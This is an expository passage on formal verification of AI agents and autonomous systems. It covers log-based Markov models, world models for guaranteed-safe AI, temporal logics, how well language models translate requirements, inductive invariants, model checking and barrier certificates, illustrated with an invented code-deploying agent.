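Wang and colleagues build their model from observed behaviour. They reduce each logged run to a sequence of states made of yes/no facts and count how often one state follows another. In one household task, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, which gives a probability of about 17%. The result is a *Markov chain*, a transition system with a probability on each step, like the three-state example. One can use it to calculate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. Wang and colleagues also analyse how far the estimates may be from the true probabilities, given the number of runs.

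Counting handles rare steps poorly. If the deploying agent follows the table exactly, a log of 1,000 tasks has about a 69% chance of containing no breach. Plain counting would then give the step from E to B a probability of zero, making B unreachable in the model. Wang and colleagues guard against this by adding a small constant to the count of every step that experts consider possible. Suppose 38 tasks in the log began in E and none led to B. Adding 1 to each of the three counts for E gives B a probability of 1/41, or 2.4%, when the true figure is 1%. B stays reachable, but its probability comes from the added constant, not the data. If the experts wrongly rule a step out, its probability remains zero.

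*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents tests for two further assumptions. The first is that the next state depends only on the current state. The test compares the chain with a version in which the next state also depends on the previous one, and penalises that version for its extra parameters. The second assumption is that the probabilities stay constant during a run. Comparing predicted and observed times to success can reveal a change. If either test fails, the logs need to be split before the counts are pooled.

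The deploying agent would break the first assumption if the staff usually switched the check back on immediately but tended to forget it when they didn't. The chance of leaving E would then depend on how long the agent had been in E, and the modeller would have to split E into two states.

On seven controlled sets of runs, the fitted chains predicted what share of held-out runs would succeed within a given number of steps, with an error of at most 0.053. This supports using the method on suitable data, but it is weaker evidence about real agents, because testing on raw logs from two widely used agent benchmarks is left to future work.

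Passing both tests does not show that the chain will stay accurate when circumstances change, because it describes one version of the agent with the users and tools it had at the time. An attacker searching for the one prompt that causes a breach does not behave like a typical user in the logs. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a failure rate measured earlier may then no longer apply.

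### The actual network in modelled surroundings

The remaining approach keeps the network itself. Let *x* be the state of the surroundings, *f* the function the network computes, and *g* the equation of motion. Each step is then

x′ = g(x, f(x)).

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls these closed-loop systems neural network control systems. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a network that drives a car and must keep a safe distance over a period of time. Bak and Tran also analysed ACAS Xu as a closed-loop system. A proof covers one network with one set of weights, so retraining the network means proving the claim again. The proof also covers only the motion that *g* describes, such as an intruder that flies straight.

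*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models by querying the model for an action in every state it can reach. The environment is a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent picks an action and the environment then moves to a new state with known probabilities. Starting from the initial state, a program prompts the language model with a description of the state, reads the chosen action and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each added state until no new ones appear. The result is a Markov chain, for which the tool Storm computes the exact probability of a violation.

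This method requires no theory of how the language model works, but it assumes that the model will give the same answer if asked again. Fixing the random seed ensures this during the test, but a deployed model that samples its answers at random may give a different answer. The method also requires a *memoryless* agent, one that is given only the current state. An environment with 10,000 states then needs at most 10,000 queries. If the agent were also given the previous state, the method could need up to 100 million queries, and agents in real use are typically given the whole conversation.

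### How an omitted transition makes a false claim provable

In any representation, the proof depends on the model including every step that can occur. Suppose the modeller forgets that the deploying agent can go from E to B, and gives E a 0.51 chance of leading to N and a 0.49 chance of leading to E. "B is never reached" now has a short proof: the agent starts in N, and both N and E lead only to N or E, so it is always in one of the two. The proof is valid for this model, but an agent that follows the original table reaches B after 2,650 tasks on average. A proof checker cannot catch the omission because it checks only the reasoning from the model.

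Wayne shows the same effect with a controller meant to keep a number *x*, between 0 and 10, within a target range of 2 to 4. At each step the controller adds 1 if *x* is below 3 and otherwise subtracts 1. A checking tool confirms that *x* eventually enters the range and stays there. Wayne then adds a step in which the world can set *x* to any value. The claim now fails, because the world can push *x* back to 0 every time the controller raises it to 1. The claim also fails for a controller that moves *x* into the range in a single step.

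The claim should still hold if the world interferes only finitely many times, and the tool appeared to confirm that. But Wayne had defined interference as any step that leaves *x* between 0 and 10, which includes the controller's steps. The controller never stops acting, so the condition "interference eventually stops" was never true, and the tool would have confirmed any conclusion drawn from it. A developer of the tool noticed the error, and Wayne changed the definition to exclude the controller's steps.

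One property that Allegrini and colleagues specify for their lifecycle model requires that no sub-task wait forever on others. If a sub-task that others depend on ends in "error", which is permanent, the ones waiting for it can never start. The property then holds only if some step is sure to take them out of the waiting state, for instance by cancelling them. Someone who models one sub-task at a time could easily leave out this step by assuming that every dependency eventually succeeds.

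Omitting a field from the state can cause the same problem. Moon and Varshney also ran their pipeline on an agent that retrieves documents before answering, but their specification template had no field for that agent's actions. When the language model could see the code, it left the nearest field empty. A policy of the form "every recorded item is permitted" then held because there were no recorded items. Dafny accepted the proof, and the deliberately damaged versions did not expose the problem. When the language model could not see the code, it used the nearest field as a substitute, and the policy was not vacuous. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each field the policy mentions is non-empty in some reachable state.

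A similar check would have caught the missing step from E to B. Before trying to prove that the agent never reaches B, the modeller can use the tool to test whether B is reachable when the approval check is off. If it isn't, the model may be missing a step, since the approval check exists to stop the agent from reaching B.

### Whether anyone can model the world faithfully

A model of software can be compared with the source code, but people and open environments have no source code to check a model against. Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want powerful AI systems to have quantitative safety guarantees based on three components: a *world model* that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

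"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 someone has proved that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of society.

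People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, so they propose listing things a person might do, without probabilities, and proving the claim for all of them. Moon and Varshney treat the AI in much the same way.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such models will not be good enough to give strong guarantees against the most serious threats. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk.

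Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA synthesiser cannot produce anything harmful would require simulating how a new virus affects a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says a similar proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, the model would have to include people's minds, and the modeller would not know whose.

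The DNA example is an objection to a broader claim than some proponents make. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that one proposal concerned synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that may require a precise list of sequences and a model of the machine, but not a simulation of the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general worry about complexity by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a claim proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound falls from 90% for 1,000 steps to 37% for 10,000. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is correct, but such a model might exist only inside the AI,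 in a form that nobody can audit.

The later post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to Dickson. It argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if it does, and the model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. The aim is a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Anything proved for every run of such a model also holds for the real system. A monitor would also compare the model with reality during use and switch to a more cautious controller if they diverged.

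A sound overapproximation is a refinement with the real world in place of the framework, because every step that occurs in the world must match one the model allows. Moon and Varshney can prove this match for their model of PocketFlow's operation, since that model is itself a formal object, but for people one can only gather evidence that the match holds.

Critics focused on this gap. A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another comment in the same discussion rejects the idea that such models could be both sound and informative, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last point goes too far, because when a guarantee depends on assumptions, there is good reason to monitor them.

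A sound but uninformative model is a more serious problem, though it affects some claims much more than others. Suppose the model lets the reviewer in the deployment example approve or reject anything at any time. "The agent never deploys without approval" can still be proved, because it does not depend on what the reviewer decides, but "the agent never deploys harmful code" fails, because the model includes a reviewer who approves harmful code. Proving the second claim would require ruling out such reviewers, which takes evidence about people, including how they respond to a persuasive AI.

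Better theorem provers do not settle the dispute, because Dickson already expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help with models. Moon and Varshney's pipeline shows that AI can now write models of small programs, although the empty field shows how errors in such a model can go unnoticed.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the main programme based on these ideas, says it dropped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities (ARIA, 2025). In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme still aims to model systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, but its first applications are in cybersecurity, where much of what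 needs modelling is software. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

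## Writing the claim in temporal logic

An English rule such as "deploy only after approval" has several readings, and a proof can establish only one of them. Writing the rule in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, requires the writer to choose one. An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do.

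Formulas are built from *atomic propositions*, which are yes/no facts about a state. For the invented agent that deploys code, N, E and B are enough, and exactly one of them is true in each state. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, give a grammar that in the notation used here reads

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Xφ | □φ | ◇φ | φ₁ U φ₂.

A formula is thus "true" (⊤), an atomic proposition *p*, or a combination of smaller formulas using "not", "and" or one of four temporal operators. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations. For example, φ → ψ stands for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ), so it is true whenever φ is false. Number the states of a run from 0. At position *i*:

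- Xφ ("next") is true if φ is true at position *i* + 1.
- □φ ("always") is true if φ is true at position *i* and every later one.
- ◇φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at position *i* or some later one.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The four claims about the deploying agent become:

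| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| B is never reached | □¬B |
| Every exception ends | □(E → ◇N) |
| Exceptions eventually stop for good | ◇□N |
| The agent is back to normal within five tasks | □(E → ◇≤5 N) |

The run N, E, E, N, N, … satisfies the second formula. The agent is in E at positions 1 and 2, and N follows at position 3. E is false at every other position, so the implication is true there. The run N, E, B, B, … violates the formula because no N follows the E at position 1.

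In the last row, ◇≤5 N abbreviates XN ∨ XXN ∨ … with up to five X's. The English claim starts counting when the agent enters E, but the formula starts a new count at every position in E. The two agree because the count that starts on entry ends first.

The order of the operators matters. A run that alternates between N and E forever satisfies □◇N ("N again and again") but violates ◇□N.

### Before and until

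"No deployment before approval" needs facts that the three-state model does not record. In a finer model with the propositions "approve" and "deploy", the obvious translation is

¬deploy U approve.

This formula requires more than the English does, because "until" requires the approval to arrive. If the reviewer rejects the change and the agent never deploys, the run violates the formula although the agent did nothing wrong. *Weak until*, written W, drops that requirement. φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ. The formula ¬deploy W approve is the safety half of the claim, and "until" adds the liveness half, ◇approve. Allegrini and colleagues give a rule for their financial planner that no agent invests before another has calculated the risk. This rule also has the weak form, ¬invest W risk_calculated.

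Both versions stop constraining the agent after the first approval. An agent that gets one approval and then deploys a hundred changes satisfies them. To demand a fresh approval each time, the formula has to start again after every deployment:

(¬deploy W approve) ∧ □(deploy → X(¬deploy W approve)).

As with the invoices, tying an approval to a particular change would take propositions that name the change.

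### Six classes of claim

Both ◇□N and □(E → ◇N) are called "liveness" properties, although the first rules out infinitely many exceptions and the second allows them. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) classify properties more finely, by how many of a run's finite beginnings must belong to a set Φ of acceptable ones. A *safety* property requires all of them to belong, a *guarantee* property at least one, a *recurrence* property infinitely many, and a *persistence* property all but finitely many. When Φ contains the beginnings that end in N, these four properties are □N, ◇N, □◇N and ◇□N, respectively.

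Two further classes come from combining these with "and", "or" and "not". *Obligation* properties combine safety and guarantee properties, while *reactivity* properties combine recurrence and persistence properties.

| Class | Typical form | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □p | The agent never makes an irreversible change without approval |
| Guarantee | ◇p | The agent delivers its report at some point |
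| Obligation | □p ∨ ◇q | If the agent ever opens a medical record, it notifies the patient at some point |
| Recurrence | □◇p | The agent checks for a stop signal again and again |
| Persistence | ◇□p | From some task on, the agent works with the approval check on |
| Reactivity | □◇p ∨ ◇□q | If staff keep approving changes for ever, the agent keeps deploying |

The implications in the table fit the forms once they are rewritten. "If it ever opens a record, it notifies the patient" becomes □¬open ∨ ◇notify. One notification satisfies this formula, however many times the agent opens the record. Requiring a notification after every opening would be □(open → ◇notify). This is a recurrence property, and so is "every exception ends".

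Every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation property, and the obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties. For example, the safety property □¬B is also a recurrence property, because a run avoids B forever exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are free of B.

The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, since ¬□p is ◇¬p, and the negation of a persistence property is a recurrence property, since ¬◇□N is □◇¬N. A counterexample to ◇□N is therefore an infinite run in which the agent is outside N infinitely often, so persistence needs its own proof methods.

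Manna and Pnueli offer the classes partly as a checklist against incomplete specifications. Their example is a specification that requires only that processes never use a shared resource at the same time. A program in which no process ever uses the resource satisfies it. For the rule "no deployment before approval", going through the classes would prompt the designers to ask what the agent must eventually do.

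### Claims that need another logic

An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so it cannot express that a safe stop is always still *possible*. Suppose some LTL formula did express this. Take a system that at each step either keeps running or stops. A stop is always possible, so all its runs satisfy the formula, including the one that never stops. If we remove the step that stops the system, only that endless run remains, so the system still satisfies the formula even though it can no longer stop.

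*Computation tree logic* (CTL) can express the claim because it puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator. The quantifier A means "on every run from here", and the quantifier E means "on at least one run from here". In CTL, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the claim is AG EF stop. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) use the same pattern in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* for a robot that must always be able to reach a certain location.

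Possibility is a weak requirement. AG(exception → EF normal) is true of the deploying agent because it can return to N from every exception, although some exceptions end in a breach. AG EF stop would also be true if stopping were entirely the agent's choice. The designers of a stop button want to know that the operator can stop the agent whatever it does. *Alternating-time temporal logic* has operators for expressing what a chosen group of participants can enforce.

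CTL cannot express some LTL properties, including ◇□N. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG N, is too strong. Suppose an agent may either stay in N forever or leave once, then return and stay forever. Every run satisfies ◇□N. But in the run that never leaves N, leaving remains possible at every step, so AG N is never true and AF AG N fails. CTL* contains both LTL and CTL.

Neither LTL nor CTL takes account of how likely a run is. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* replaces the quantifier with a threshold, as in P≥0.95[◇≤5 N], "the chance of reaching N within five tasks is at least 95%". By the transition table, the chance for an agent that has just entered E is

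0.50 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + 0.49³ + 0.49⁴) ≈ 0.953.

The agent meets a 95% threshold but not a 99% one. Dropping the deadline raises the chance only to 0.50/0.51, or about 98%, because the remaining exceptions end in B.

Physical quantities need real numbers and real time. In *signal temporal logic* (STL), the operators carry time intervals and the propositions can be inequalities. Sogokon and colleagues write the rule that a vehicle keeps a minimum distance from an obstacle as

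□[0,∞) dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min.

STL also has a quantitative version that returns a margin instead of true or false. For this formula, the margin is the smallest value of dist − d_min over the run. If the vehicle must stay at least 2 metres away, a closest approach of 2.3 metres gives a margin of 0.3, and one of 1.9 metres gives −0.1. The margin measures how narrowly one run passed or failed, not the probability of failure.

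Many agent tasks end, and *finite-trace LTL* (LTLf), which Dantas and colleagues use for their finite plans, evaluates "always" and "eventually" only up to the last state. On a finite trace, the persistence formula ◇□N and the weaker □◇N are both true exactly when the last state is N, so they no longer distinguish exceptions that stop for good from exceptions that keep recurring. A log that happens to end in N satisfies both formulas, but it gives no information about the next task.

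Some claims compare runs with each other. Clarkson and Schneider named them *hyperproperties*, and Sogokon and colleagues illustrate them with a robot that must take the shortest route: nobody can tell from one journey whether a shorter one existed. For AI agents the important case is non-leakage. If two runs differ only in a secret, such as a customer's card number, everything that outsiders see should be the same:

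∀π ∀π′: □(in_π = in_π′) → □(out_π = out_π′),

where π and π′ are runs of the same system, "in" is the non-secret input and "out" is what outsiders can observe.

No condition on single runs can replace this. Among agents that read a secret bit and then output one bit, an agent that always outputs 0 leaks nothing, and neither does one that always outputs 1. Together, these two agents can produce all four combinations of secret and output. Any single-run condition that both agents satisfy must therefore allow all four combinations, so an agent that outputs the secret itself also satisfies it.

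If a language model samples its answers, two runs may differ even with the same secret. The comparison then has to hold the random choices fixed or use the probabilities of the outputs.

### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

A verifier can report "no violation found" for an unsafe agent if the formula is wrong. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. Several common mistakes cause it, and each is easy to test for.

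The formula □(E → ◇N) is true of every run in which the trigger E never occurs. If the modeller forgot the step from N to E, or if no part of the model ever sets the proposition E, the proof succeeds at once. Logicians call such a formula *vacuously* true. The modeller can detect this mistake by replacing ◇N with "false" and running the verifier again. The new formula, □(E → false), means that exceptions never happen. If the verifier proves it too, the original proof did not depend on ◇N.

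A missing "always" is easy to overlook. The formula E → ◇N tests E only at position 0. The agent starts in N, so E is false there and the formula is true of every run, including N, E, B, B, …. One way to catch this error is to keep a short list of known good and bad runs, evaluate every new formula on them, and check whether any bad run satisfies it.

Language models make this mistake too. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) collected 450 translations from six models and counted 18 errors in which an expected temporal operator was missing.

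The same list of runs catches a subtler error that they found. One requirement permits a manual override of an automatic mode except under two conditions, *e* and *h*. GPT-5 mini translated it as

□((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → Xp),

where *a* means that the automatic mode is active and *p* that the override is permitted. When *e* is true, the left side is false and the implication holds whatever *p* is. The formula requires the override in ordinary conditions but never forbids it in the exceptional ones. A run in which *e* and *p* stay true together shows this immediately. The prohibition needs its own formula, □((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

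Misplaced brackets change the *scope* of an operator. □E → ◇N differs from □(E → ◇N) only in its brackets, but it means "if the agent is in E forever, it is eventually in N", which an agent that starts in N satisfies automatically. When a rule has two possible readings, a tool can search for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other, such as N, E, B, B, … for this pair. The person who wrote the rule can then decide, without reading any logic, whether that run is acceptable.

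A formula misstates a deadline when it counts steps but the rule limits elapsed time. ◇≤5 N allows five tasks, which might take a minute or a week. If the agent hangs in the middle of a task, the model takes no further step, so the deadline never expires. To test for this error, one can add a clock to the state and use the tool to search for a run that meets the deadline in steps but misses it in elapsed time. If such a run exists, the rule needs a logic with real time, such as STL, and the model needs a way for time to pass while the agent is doing nothing.

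More general checks don't catch any of these. Quansah and Bonnah's translator rejects contradictory formulas, which no run could satisfy, and trivially true ones, which every run satisfies. Among its wrong translations, 8.7% did not parse, 12.3% were contradictory and 7.4% were trivially true. The other 71.6% passed the checks. In a sample of 100 that passed, 41 had the wrong scope and 28 used the wrong temporal operator, most often by confusing "until" with a similar operator such as weak until.

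### How well language models translate requirements

Few people who know what an agent should do can write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate the requirements into it. Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck of the whole field. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct, meaning that they expressed the intended requirement and weren't just well formed.

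Those figures come from *Planetarium*, a benchmark that Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues first posted in July 2024. The lower one is for GPT-4o without worked examples, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, a small open model, after training on the task. The target language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a problem consists of objects, a starting situation and a goal. The task descriptions are about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

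Zuo and colleagues converted each translation into a graph and tested whether it matched the reference problem apart from names. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% had a solution, so checking that a planner can solve the problem would have missed most of the errors. Many errors came from adding object types that the given domain did not use, rather than from misunderstanding the goal.

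Newer models do far better on this benchmark, so the 2024 range is no longer a fair description of what the best models can do. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested each model on about 60 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 was semantically correct on 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 96.7%. After up to two rounds of automatic feedback, Opus reached 100%. The test problems were smaller than most in the full Planetarium set. Together with those from a similar benchmark, they averaged about 18 facts, while about 80% of the full set has more than 40. They were still not trivial, since GPT-4.1 mini scored only 18.3%.

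Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report similar rates for goals that video game testers wrote informally. Every model they tried was correct more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. Their task was easier in one respect because the models translated only the goal. All three researchers work for Filuta AI.

Results on planning problems with durations and numerical quantities remain harder to judge. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed Rosa and colleagues' automatic checks on 93% to 100% of these problems but reproduced the reference problem on only 7% to 25%. The comparison is strict, so some mismatches may be legitimate alternatives. The automatic checks are also unreliable because they include a language model as critic. People who reviewed 24 outputs found that the critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful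 ones and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

None of these results measures how well models translate safety rules that apply over time, since a planning goal describes where a run should end. There is less evidence on temporal logic, and it is less encouraging. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, first-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The test had only 15 requirements, so one requirement shifts a model's score by up to seven points. The grading may also have been lenient, since it accepted every translation of one requirement, including (f ∨ ¬a) → Xe, which has no "always" and so constrains only the start of a run.

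Quansah and Bonnah report much lower figures on a test set drawn from more than 200,000 requirements: 27.8% for their own three-billion-parameter system, 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.7% for GPT-4o. The general-purpose models are old. The test also counts a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to a single reference formula, which penalises reasonable alternative readings of ambiguous sentences. Small models improve considerably when software enforces the grammar and supplies relevant examples. In *LTLGuard* (2026), this raised a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from 31.4% to 67.1% correct.

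If each rule had an independent 83% chance of being translated correctly, a set of ten would be entirely correct only about 16% of the time. In practice the errors cluster on particular wordings, so simply repeating the translation is a poor safeguard. The models translated the override rule correctly in 17% of attempts, and four of the six failed it all five times. They did almost as badly on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while everyone else listens, often translating only one half. Both rules are short and concern permissions, as many rules for AI agents do.

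An alternative is to restrict the English. Dwyer and colleagues catalogued recurring patterns, such as "Q follows every P", so that users can look up the formula instead of writing it themselves. NASA's tool FRET accepts requirements in a limited form of English with a fixed meaning and automatically translates them into temporal logic. This removes the translation error, but the writer has to learn the restricted language and can still choose a sentence that does not express the intended rule.

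## Proving the claim for every run

A formula such as □¬B covers infinitely many runs, so nobody can prove it by going through them one at a time. The usual proof instead finds an *inductive invariant*, a condition I on single states that meets three obligations:

1. I is true in every starting state.
2. If I is true in a state, it is still true after any step the system can take from there.
3. Every state in which I is true satisfies the claim.

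The first two obligations imply that I is true at position 0 of any run, and so at position 1, position 2, and every later position. The third then implies that the claim is true at all of those positions.

The first and third obligations are conditions on one state. The second compares a state with the next one, as a postcondition compares an operation's input with its output. None of them refers to a whole run, so all three are static and can be proved in ordinary logic, without temporal operators. A dynamic claim can therefore have an entirely static proof. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that one can establish the obligations from a program's code without following any run.

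For the invented agent that deploys code, no such proof of □¬B exists, because the run N, E, B violates the claim. The designers have to change the agent. Suppose they remove every irreversible operation from its tools while the approval check is off, and the 0.01 chance of a breach becomes an extra chance of returning to N:

| State before the task | N after it | E after it | B after it |
|---|---|---|---|
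| N | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| E | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let I be "the state is N or E". The agent starts in N, so the first obligation holds. N and E each lead only to N or E, so the second holds. Neither state is B, so the third holds. This proves □¬B for runs of any length. The proof uses only the zeros in the table, so it remains valid even if the other numbers are wrong.

The same proof works for the faulty model that omitted the step from E to B, so the repair is valid only if the designers actually removed the operations.

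### Strengthening a claim until it proves itself

In the repaired model, "the state is N or E" is equivalent to "the state is not B", so the claim is its own invariant. Most claims are too weak to be their own invariants. Suppose a finer model records whether the check is on, whether irreversible operations are available, and whether a breach has happened. Switching the check off also makes the operations unavailable, and switching it on restores them.

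"No breach has happened" is true in every state this system can reach, but it fails the second obligation. In a state where the check is off, the operations are available and no breach has happened yet, the claim is true but the next step can make it false. The system never reaches that state, but the claim doesn't rule it out. The stronger condition "no breach has happened, and the operations are available only if the check is on" rules that state out, and every step preserves the condition.

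Failed attempts of this kind are useful because a tool can report the state from which the proof fails. The modeller then checks whether the system can reach that state. If it can, the system may have a bug. Otherwise, the modeller needs to add a condition to the invariant that excludes the state.

The right condition can be awkward even in tiny systems. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a dealer and two players pass tokens. The dealer can pass a token to the first player while the game is active and pick up new tokens while it is inactive. The game never switches between active and inactive. The first player can always pass a token to the second, who starts with none. The claim is that the dealer and both players never all hold tokens at the same time.

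That claim is true but not inductive. If both players held tokens in an inactive game and the dealer then received one, the claim would become false. The invariant "either the game is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has none" works. No simple list of facts joined by "or" is enough, so an automatic search restricted to such lists would fail. Another approach is to prove first that the game is active or some player has no token. Once that is established, every step preserves the original claim. Protocols that keep several servers in agreement need far more complicated invariants, and finding them is a large part of the work.

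### Model checking

If the model has finitely many states, a program called a *model checker* can determine whether the claim holds without anyone supplying an invariant. For example, it checks "every exception ends", □(E → ◇N), for the repaired agent in four steps.

1. It negates the claim. The result, ◇(E ∧ □¬N), is true of runs in which the agent enters E and is never in N again.
2. It builds an automaton that accepts exactly those runs. The automaton starts in the mode "waiting" and can stay there for ever. When it reads an E, it may also move to "stuck". It stays in "stuck" as long as it reads E or B, and an N leaves it with no permitted move. It accepts a run if some permitted sequence of moves visits "stuck" infinitely often.
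3. It combines the automaton with the system, as one does with an automaton for bad beginnings. The reachable pairs are (N, waiting), (E, waiting) and (E, stuck).
4. It searches for a reachable loop that passes through "stuck". In a finite system, a run can visit that mode infinitely often only by going round such a loop.

The agent can finish a task in E and start the next one in E, so (E, stuck) leads back to itself and the search finds a loop. The checker reports the run N, E, E, E, … as a counterexample, so the claim is false. This run has probability zero under the probabilities in the table, but a claim in linear temporal logic must hold on every run, however improbable. If the search had found no loop, every run would have satisfied the claim.

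For □¬B the last step is simpler, because the checker only has to determine whether it can reach a state where B holds. It visits N and E, finds no other reachable states and stops. The set of visited states is an inductive invariant, which the checker has found by brute force.

Brute force runs into *state explosion*. Twenty agents with three states each have 3²⁰ combined states, or about 3.5 billion, and each additional agent triples the number. Model checkers postpone the problem but don't remove it, by representing huge sets of states with one formula or merging states that differ only in irrelevant ways. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking them all would in principle settle whether it is safe. But real machines have billions of bits, as Kang and Kim note, so checking every state is impractical.

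A common compromise is *bounded model checking*, which looks only for violations within *k* steps, as Alloy's search does. Checking only a small configuration can also miss errors. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MongoDB's specification of its distributed transactions contained an error that occurs only when one transaction goes through two routers. The model checker missed it because its configuration had only one router.

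Bounded search can still help prove a claim for every run if someone proposes an invariant I. The search then starts from every state that satisfies I, reachable or not, and checks one step ahead. If no step leads to a state that violates I, the second obligation holds for runs of any length in a model of that size.

### How likely a breach is

Suppose the designers cannot take the irreversible operations away. □¬B then stays false, and the useful question is how soon a breach is likely. For a Markov chain, one can calculate the answer exactly. Let *n* be the average number of tasks before a breach when the agent starts in N, and *e* the average when it starts in E. Each equation counts one task and then continues from wherever that task leads:

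n = 1 + 0.98n + 0.02e

e = 1 + 0.50n + 0.49e

The first equation gives n = 50 + e. Substituting this into the second gives 0.01e = 26, so e = 2,600 and n = 2,650.

For the chance of a breach within a fixed number of tasks, let p_k be the chance within *k* tasks from N, and q_k the chance from E. Both are 0 when k = 0, and after that

p_k = 0.98p_{k−1} + 0.02q_{k−1}

q_k = 0.50p_{k−1} + 0.49q_{k−1} + 0.01.

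Repeating this 1,000 times gives p₁₀₀₀ ≈ 0.31, the agent's chance of a breach over 1,000 tasks. After 10,000 tasks the chance is about 98%, and over unlimited time it is 100%.

These results depend heavily on *r*, the chance of going from E to B, for which the logs contain the least evidence. If the 0.50 stays fixed, the average is 50 + 26/*r* tasks, so halving *r* nearly doubles it. To bring the 1,000-task risk below 5%, the designers would have to cut *r* from 0.01 to about 0.0013, and a few dozen logged exceptions are too few to determine whether they have succeeded. For chains too large to solve, tools estimate the probability from sampled runs.

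### Barriers and reachable sets

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a model checker cannot list its states. A *barrier certificate* applies the idea of an inductive invariant to such systems. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, define it as a smooth function β on states with three properties:

- β(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
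- β(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- Wherever β(x) = 0, the system's motion makes β decrease.

A run could become unsafe only if β rose from zero or below to above zero. Because β changes continuously, it would have to pass upwards through zero, which the third property rules out.

For example, let *x* be the difference in degrees between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose the heating changes *x* at the rate −x. The room starts within 1 degree of the target, and a difference of 2 degrees or more is unsafe. The function β(x) = x² − 2 is a barrier because it is at most −1 at the start, at least 2 in the unsafe region, and decreasing wherever it equals zero. At those points x² = 2, so β changes at the rate 2x × (−x) = −4.

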